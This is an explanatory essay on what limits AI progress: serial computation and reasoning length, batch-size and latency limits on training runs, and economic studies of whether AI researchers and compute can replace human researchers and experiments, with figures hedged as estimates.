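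For other problems, such as evaluating a logic circuit, nobody has found anything like the trick with pairs. A circuit consists of gates, each of which turns one or two earlier values (true or false) into a new one. Computing its final value is easy one gate at a time, but a chain of a million gates takes a million steps that way, and no known method brings every circuit down to a few rounds. This problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that one machine can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and a programmer can efficiently rewrite any of them as a circuit. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore speed up everything in P.

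Most researchers believe that some problems in P have no efficient parallel method, but nobody has proved it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes this and calls such problems inherently serial. One of its examples is Rule 110, which produces rows of cells one after another. Whether a cell is on or off in the next row depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, and eight rules cover every case. To find the millionth row, a program apparently has to compute all the rows before it.

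Rule 90 looks just as simple. It switches a cell on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. But it has a shortcut. A cell's state after 2, 4, 8 or any other power of 2 steps depends only on the two cells that many places to its left and right, so a program can reach the millionth row in at most 20 jumps.

Machines can also avoid a sequence by guessing all the intermediate values at once and checking every step at the same time. For a chain of 100 true-or-false values, about one guess in 10^30 is right. Parallel work can therefore replace sequential work even here, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

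### How many steps a model can take

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text together in a fixed number of layers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so one pass takes the same number of sequential steps whether the problem is adding 2 + 2 or evaluating a circuit of a million gates. Widening the layers lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

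Liu and colleagues bring together several theorems that make this precise. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision, and a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, then in one pass it can solve only problems in TC0, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If the conjecture about P is right, evaluating circuits of arbitrary depth isn't in that class. The same limit applies to Mamba and other linear state-space models, which also process their input in parallel.

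Writing out intermediate reasoning removes the limit. A model can write down each gate's value, look it up when a later gate needs it, and so work through a million gates in about a million tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 80,000 sequential layers of computation.

Repeated passes don't always add depth in this way. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine the whole answer over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass is in TC0, so is the whole process, however many passes it makes. The error falls roughly in proportion to the number of passes, so a fixed number gets close enough, and a fixed number of shallow passes is still a shallow computation. This fits experiments they cite, in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 passes and a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The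 theorem doesn't cover models trained for a different objective, or problems whose answers become more complex as the problem grows.

Liu and colleagues therefore argue that progress in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of physical systems needs more sequential compute, not just more parallel compute. They cite an experiment in which a simulated humanoid learned to move. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, which has over 100 times as many parameters. They also cite the board game Hex, where programs play better the more positions they search before each move.

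They acknowledge that a problem can be inherently serial in general even though most cases that come up in practice have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also acknowledge that for problems harder than P, most of the computation goes into searching through an exponential number of possibilities. This last exception is broad. It includes finding proofs, which is largely a search, and a search divides well among machines.

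The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can infer little from them about a problem of any particular size. A school mathematics problem with ten dependent steps might fit into 80 layers. Liu and colleagues class mathematical question answering as inherently serial because its steps resemble a circuit, but only experiments can show whether the questions people actually ask are deep enough for this to matter.

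### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

In results that Liu and colleagues cite, longer reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens in total, on four sets of competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer reasoning kept helping until the text no longer fitted in the model's context.

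*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that take a model many turns. The researchers had Google's Gemma3 12B answer each turn many times without thinking, using as many tokens in total as when it reasoned step by step. Voting among those answers helped only slightly and did not match a larger model that answered without thinking. Step-by-step reasoning did far better than either.

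But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 thinking tokens, several independent chains gave about 22 percent more accuracy than a single chain that the researchers kept extending with the instruction to wait and think more. The advantage over a single chain forced to an exact length was about 47 percent. Extending a chain could even lower accuracy. *AgentTTS* (2025) relays one explanation, that a long chain may spoil intermediate results that were already correct.

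How researchers lengthen a chain probably explains much of the conflict. In the mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning had trained the model to control the length of its reasoning. The other approach, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), is to stop a model from finishing. The software blocks the marker that ends the model's thinking and adds the word "Wait", up to six times in these tests. Accuracy kept rising, but only to some extent. A model that has already done every step it can may have nothing useful to add. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which examines cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, tests models told to reason for longer separately from models that do so without being told to, for much the same reason.

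Most of these comparisons also use voting to choose among the short chains. The short chains would do better with a good verifier instead.

Suppose a problem takes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and each attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time. With 16,000 tokens and a perfect checker, at least one of four attempts will succeed 87 percent of the time. A single 16,000-token chain would match that only if the model were very good at correcting its own mistakes. But if the problem takes 10,000 tokens, four 4,000-token chains all fail, while the single chain has room to finish. So a developer should make each chain long enough to finish the problem, then use any remaining tokens for more attempts.

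Harder problems tend to need longer chains of steps. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel attempts use so much compute on hard problems that more of it has to go to single answers. Nobody has yet worked out how to divide compute between the two for different kinds of work. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), practitioners can't use earlier comparisons to choose a method for a given field.

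A long chain also sets a minimum waiting time. At the one-chip speed of 57 tokens a second from the memory section's example, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes 29 minutes, and running more chains doesn't shorten that. Current chips are also poorly suited to this kind of work. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which trains models that carry information forward one step at a time, describes its workload of many small programs waiting for one another as close to the worst case for today's hardware.

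### Why larger training batches stop helping

Training is sequential too. The model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how each parameter should change to lower the loss, then updates them all. The next batch starts from the updated parameters. Developers can spread one batch over thousands of chips, so a larger batch lets them use more chips at once.

A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the best change, which allows a bigger step. But once the estimate is precise, more text adds little to it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use in their analysis. With a batch of b tokens, one update lowers the loss by

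ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise measures how noisy the estimates are. At b = b_noise, an update achieves half the maximum. This is the critical batch size, beyond which returns fall quickly. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 percent of the maximum, so the run needs 45 percent fewer updates but reads 5.5 times as much text.

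If b_noise stays constant, the number of updates S and the amount of text E needed to reach a given loss satisfy

S_min/S + E_min/E = 1

where S_min is the fewest updates that would do with unlimited text, and E_min is the least text that would do with unlimited updates. This is the constant-elasticity formula with r = −1, so the elasticity of substitution between sequential updates and parallel data is 0.5. From the critical batch size, unlimited parallel data can only halve the number of updates.

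The critical batch size grows during training and with the size of the run. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the rule they fitted for it as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same exponent with a constant of 22.91, and keeps its batches at least 20 percent below the result to be safe.

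With the smaller constant, a run on 15 trillion tokens can use batches of about 28 million tokens and takes about 540,000 updates. With a hundred times the data, batches could be only about 8.7 times as large, so the run would take about 11.5 times as many updates. The number of updates that must run one after another therefore keeps growing with the data.

### How large a run the delays allow

The steps within each update must also happen in order. The text passes forward through the layers to produce predictions, and the corrections then pass backward. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four matrix multiplications per layer, two in each direction. They found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. Communication between chips adds a similar delay, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, however many chips share it.

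Epoch AI considers a model with 120 layers, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Each update takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can fit at most about 1.8 billion updates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips cannot take a three-month run beyond this limit, called the latency wall.

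The wall is proportional to

(batch size × length of run / (layers × delay))^2

so a mistake of a factor of 3 in any of these shifts it about ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves say the estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. Overtraining brings the wall closer. With ten times the usual tokens per parameter, as in Llama 3 70B, the same number of updates trains a model with a tenth of the parameters, and the wall falls to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

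Efficiency falls long before a training run reaches the latency wall. As developers divide each multiplication among more chips, the pieces become so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. At first, ten times as many chips still deliver roughly five times the computing speed, but at the latency wall they add none. The table gives the size at which a three-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips drops below 80 percent of the efficiency of a single chip.

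| Assumptions | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 system of 2024 | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fast links between all chips, not only groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Shorter delays and fast links together | 5 × 10^31 |
| Standard system, batches that grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10^30 |
| Standard system, batches that grow as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10^33 |

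Epoch AI published the figure that uses Zhang and colleagues' batches as a revision, because their paper had appeared only days before Epoch AI's own. The revision moves the limit by a factor of about 150 and, by rough arithmetic, would push the latency wall out about a thousandfold. Both results extrapolate from models thousands of times smaller. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's rule optimistic for this purpose because DeepSeek had overtrained many of the models it is based on.

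So the limit depends mostly on the training method. A better training algorithm could raise the critical batch size, which no law of physics fixes. Developers could also use fewer, wider layers, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this reduces a model's performance. They estimate that even specialised links already on sale in 2024 would allow efficient training runs of about 10^30 FLOP.

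Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because each update must wait until the model finishes its attempts. If each attempt takes 29 minutes, a 90-day run can fit about 4,400 rounds. Developers can overlap the rounds by starting new attempts before the latest update is ready, but those attempts come from a slightly outdated model.

### How long a training run is worth

A longer run allows more updates. The limit rises with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length quadruples the limit. But a developer who starts early has to commit to the chips and methods available then, and a rival who starts later with better ones may finish with a better model.

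Suppose the release date is fixed and the run lasts t years. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g, the effective compute is proportional to

t × e^(−gt)

which is highest at t = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3 times a year and in hardware for the same price at 1.35 times a year. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

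Extending a training run from three months to 8.6 would raise the latency wall about eightfold, to 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP. By the same rule, the efficient limit of a standard H100 system would rise to 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP. This helps explain why Epoch AI's 2024 study, as reported by The Decoder, ranked power and chip production ahead of latency as obstacles to runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the best run length would fall to 5.7 months, and the latency wall would drop by more than half.

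The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the maximum worthwhile length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute is growing by a factor of 5 a year when runs stop getting longer, its growth will slow to a factor of about 3.6 a year unless developers add chips faster.

### How many years of growth remain

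xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the fourfold rate in its 2024 study. The table projects forward from Grok 4 at the fivefold rate and at 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

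| Limit for a three-month run | Compute (FLOP) | Date at 5 times a year | Date at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency falls, original estimate | 2 × 10^28 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Efficiency falls, with larger batches | 3 × 10^30 | End of 2030 | Early 2035 |
| Latency wall, original estimate | 2 × 10^31 | Early 2032 | Early 2037 |

Developers now rarely publish the size of their training runs. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it already uses about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the earliest of these limits is a year away.

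Public text would also run short at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would use about 260 trillion tokens, nearly all of the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text. A run at the latency wall would use about 8,000 trillion, so a developer could reach the wall only by training mostly on something other than public text.

Money is another obstacle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. If chips keep getting cheaper at Epoch AI's rate of 1.35 times a year, a run of 3 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2030 would still cost more than $450 billion.

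## Can AI labour and compute replace human researchers and experiments?

Most of the floors described so far depend on the method, so research can move them. Stronger weight decay reduced the amount of text a model needs, better tests raise the precision ceiling, and a new training algorithm might allow larger batches. If AI systems could do this research, developers could use compute to develop better methods, and the floors might move quickly. That won't work if research itself requires a minimum amount of some input that more compute can't replace.

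Research on AI takes both thinking and experiments. Somebody has to choose what to try, write the code and interpret the results, and the experiments need compute to train test models. Human judgement will be the scarce input if AI can do only part of the thinking. If AI can do all of it, compute may be scarce instead, because however many AI researchers there are, they will still have to test their ideas.

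### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies exchange researchers for research compute. In their model, a company's algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is research effort, which combines labour and research compute using the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

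Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the company's compute stays fixed. Better algorithms then let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, research effort can grow without limit, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort, and progress can become explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. But a φ above 1 would mean that a fixed team of humans would also make ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

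They estimated the elasticity from what companies bought as prices changed. In logarithms, the rule that ties a producer's mix of inputs to their prices is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, c is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu collected these figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so by this measure researchers and compute replace each other easily.

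However, a test on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one. In a second version of their estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments the size of the company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which the inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

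Both results come from the same rise in companies' spending on research compute relative to staff. Compute was getting cheaper over the period, and buyers spend a larger share of their money on something that gets cheaper only if it easily replaces the alternative. This suggests that compute can easily replace staff. But a frontier-sized experiment was getting more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest model needs four times as much of it, the experiment costs twice as much. Buyers spend a larger share on something that gets more expensive when they can't easily do without it, so the same rise in spending also suggests that staff can't easily replace frontier-sized experiments.

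Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight in the formula, and AI multiplies the labour while experimental compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 0.89 (raw compute, different prices) | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 0 (frontier-sized experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

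The 0.89 comes from a check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the result as similar to their main one, but because it is below 1, it implies a ceiling, although a very distant one. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be above 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49.

The estimate for frontier-sized experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's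 research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not change either elasticity unless the true ratio shifted over time.

Whitfill and Wu also warn that they don't know which version is right. Their staff numbers include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the data cover only four companies. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

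In Whitfill and Wu's second version, small experiments can replace large ones, but only at a fixed rate. That rate could improve if AI researchers became better at predicting a large model's behaviour from small tests. The same compute would then provide more useful experiments, and the ceiling would rise. The need for frontier-sized experiments is therefore a method-dependent floor. Such predictions are still rough, though, as the 8 percent error in Qin's twentyfold extrapolation showed.

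### How strong the feedback would have to be

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, study when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their analysis, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find further improvements. Bottlenecks can weaken this loop at two points. A shortage of human judgement, of compute for experiments or of compute to run AI researchers reduces what a more capable model adds to research. A shortage of data or training compute reduces what a better algorithm adds to a model's capability.

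Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of capability
- the points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Capability here means the score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, so the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

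When algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, capability rises by about 7 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, compounded, effort roughly triples too, enough to triple efficiency again the next year without new staff or chips. If each point adds more than 15 percent, progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold increase in productivity. The natural log of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 16 gives 0.087 per point, well below the threshold.

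Neither figure is precise enough to settle the question. The paper also cites two other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Tenfold growth a year would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain, while growth of 2.5 times a year would raise it to 18 percent.

The 9 percent average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only human work. If that accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in it comes to about 3 percent per point for research as a whole. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and do not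 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The AI companies' other measures have also risen, but all are self-reported. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started below 1 percent. These figures measure how much the companies use AI and, to some extent, how well it makes research decisions, but not how much faster their algorithms improve.

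METR came closer to measuring that in an experiment that paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing results for longer. The agents' levelling off was measured in a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, though it fits the falling returns from repeated attempts at other problems.

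### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the best-known case that human work will remain a bottleneck. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy. In its model, machines can fully replace people within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the scarcest tasks, the weak links, cap total output.

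Suppose a research project has ten equally important tasks, with one researcher on each and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. If AI does nine of the tasks infinitely fast, output rises at most tenfold. If the nine researchers it replaces all move to the tenth task and are equally good at it, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Output can therefore grow enormously even if AI cannot do one of the tasks, provided that people can move to that task. They may not all be able to, since a good programmer may not be good at choosing hypotheses. Once they have moved, only more people or better methods can raise the limit further.

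Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower, because faster machines doing the same tasks contributed little by themselves.

In the model's simulations, machines also take over tasks in research. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

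These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". The history they study also consists mostly of machines that each did one particular job. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how general-purpose AI will be. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

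The disagreement is mainly about how soon AI can do the last human tasks, since Jones and Tonetti agree that growth becomes explosive once it can do them. Choosing hypotheses does not logically require a human.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI is already very good at one stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

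| Measure | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Measures further from writing code rose less. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still review changes and prepare releases, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If the two have equal weights and human effort stays the same, unlimited AI output would raise the result of a stage by at most 26 percent.

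They also found that the number of new apps rose across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. This could mean that the extra apps were poor or that users hadn't found them. The count of releases may also understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than before. Even so, a large increase in code has not yet led to a similar increase in software that people use.

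*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

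Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold from their early 2025 level. He et al.'s main estimate of the gain from AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold, because it excludes the effects of company-wide changes. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
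| Reviewed with written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests that got written comments from a person rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review grew much less than the amount of code. The company handled the other pull requests with AI reviewers and approvals without comments.

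This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. If these results are right, much of the human review was replaceable, so it was a weaker bottleneck than it looked. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

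Both studies are about ordinary software, where a reviewer can often judge a change by reading it. In AI research, a change may look right and still make a large model worse, and finding that out takes an experiment.

### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

The research group Forethought argued in a 2026 essay that data shortages would slow AI-led research without stopping it from accelerating. Developers could run short of more data like what they already have (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or data on skills that their existing data don't show at all (coverage).

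Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of text to be a problem. Progress in algorithms means getting the same capability from less compute and less text, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Public text may run short, but AI researchers would be looking for ways to need less of it.

Quality gets harder to improve once AI is better than the best human experts. Until then, a developer can draw on human experts and existing software. After that, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

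Gaps in training data become a problem when AI invents new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs, but no such literature exists for a method that an AI invented last week. A model that needs many examples to learn might therefore become worse at research once the work depends on its own discoveries. The developer could have AI write the missing material, though this would take compute.

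Forethought expects each of these problems to cause a one-time slowdown, because afterwards every step is harder by about the same amount. Suppose that AI would have taken 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If one of these problems makes each step take 50 percent longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

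The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the handicap staying the same. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the second 6 times as long, both would take 6 months and there would be no acceleration. The handicap could grow if better examples became harder to check, as stronger models' mistakes often are. Forethought replies that setting and checking hard problems is easier than solving them. That is true of much mathematics and programming, but less obviously true of research judgement, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was right.

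The argument also relies on AI eventually learning from as few examples as people do. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Forethought cites the human brain as proof that better learning is possible. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound, which Forethought takes as a sign that a good learning method would transfer to new fields. However, Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much language models have improved so far at learning from few examples.

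A reader commented on the essay that good judgement about research at a moving frontier may itself require learning from few examples, because each new method starts with so few. If so, AI would need a better way to learn from few examples before its research could accelerate, and couldn't rely on that acceleration to find one. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Its claim that acceleration would continue applies only once that research is automated.

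Forethought's case is weakest on compute, which it treats as a separate question. It estimates that a tenfold increase in thinking would make software progress about three times as fast. This estimate gives thinking and compute equal weight and in effect assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, the same increase in thinking would add nothing without more compute.

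Forethought also concedes that some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, and that this could very plausibly block the acceleration if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more training compute.

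They also suggest why past improvements may have favoured large training runs. Compute kept growing, so researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that made the most of a fixed amount. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have that reason, and might find algorithms that human researchers never looked for.
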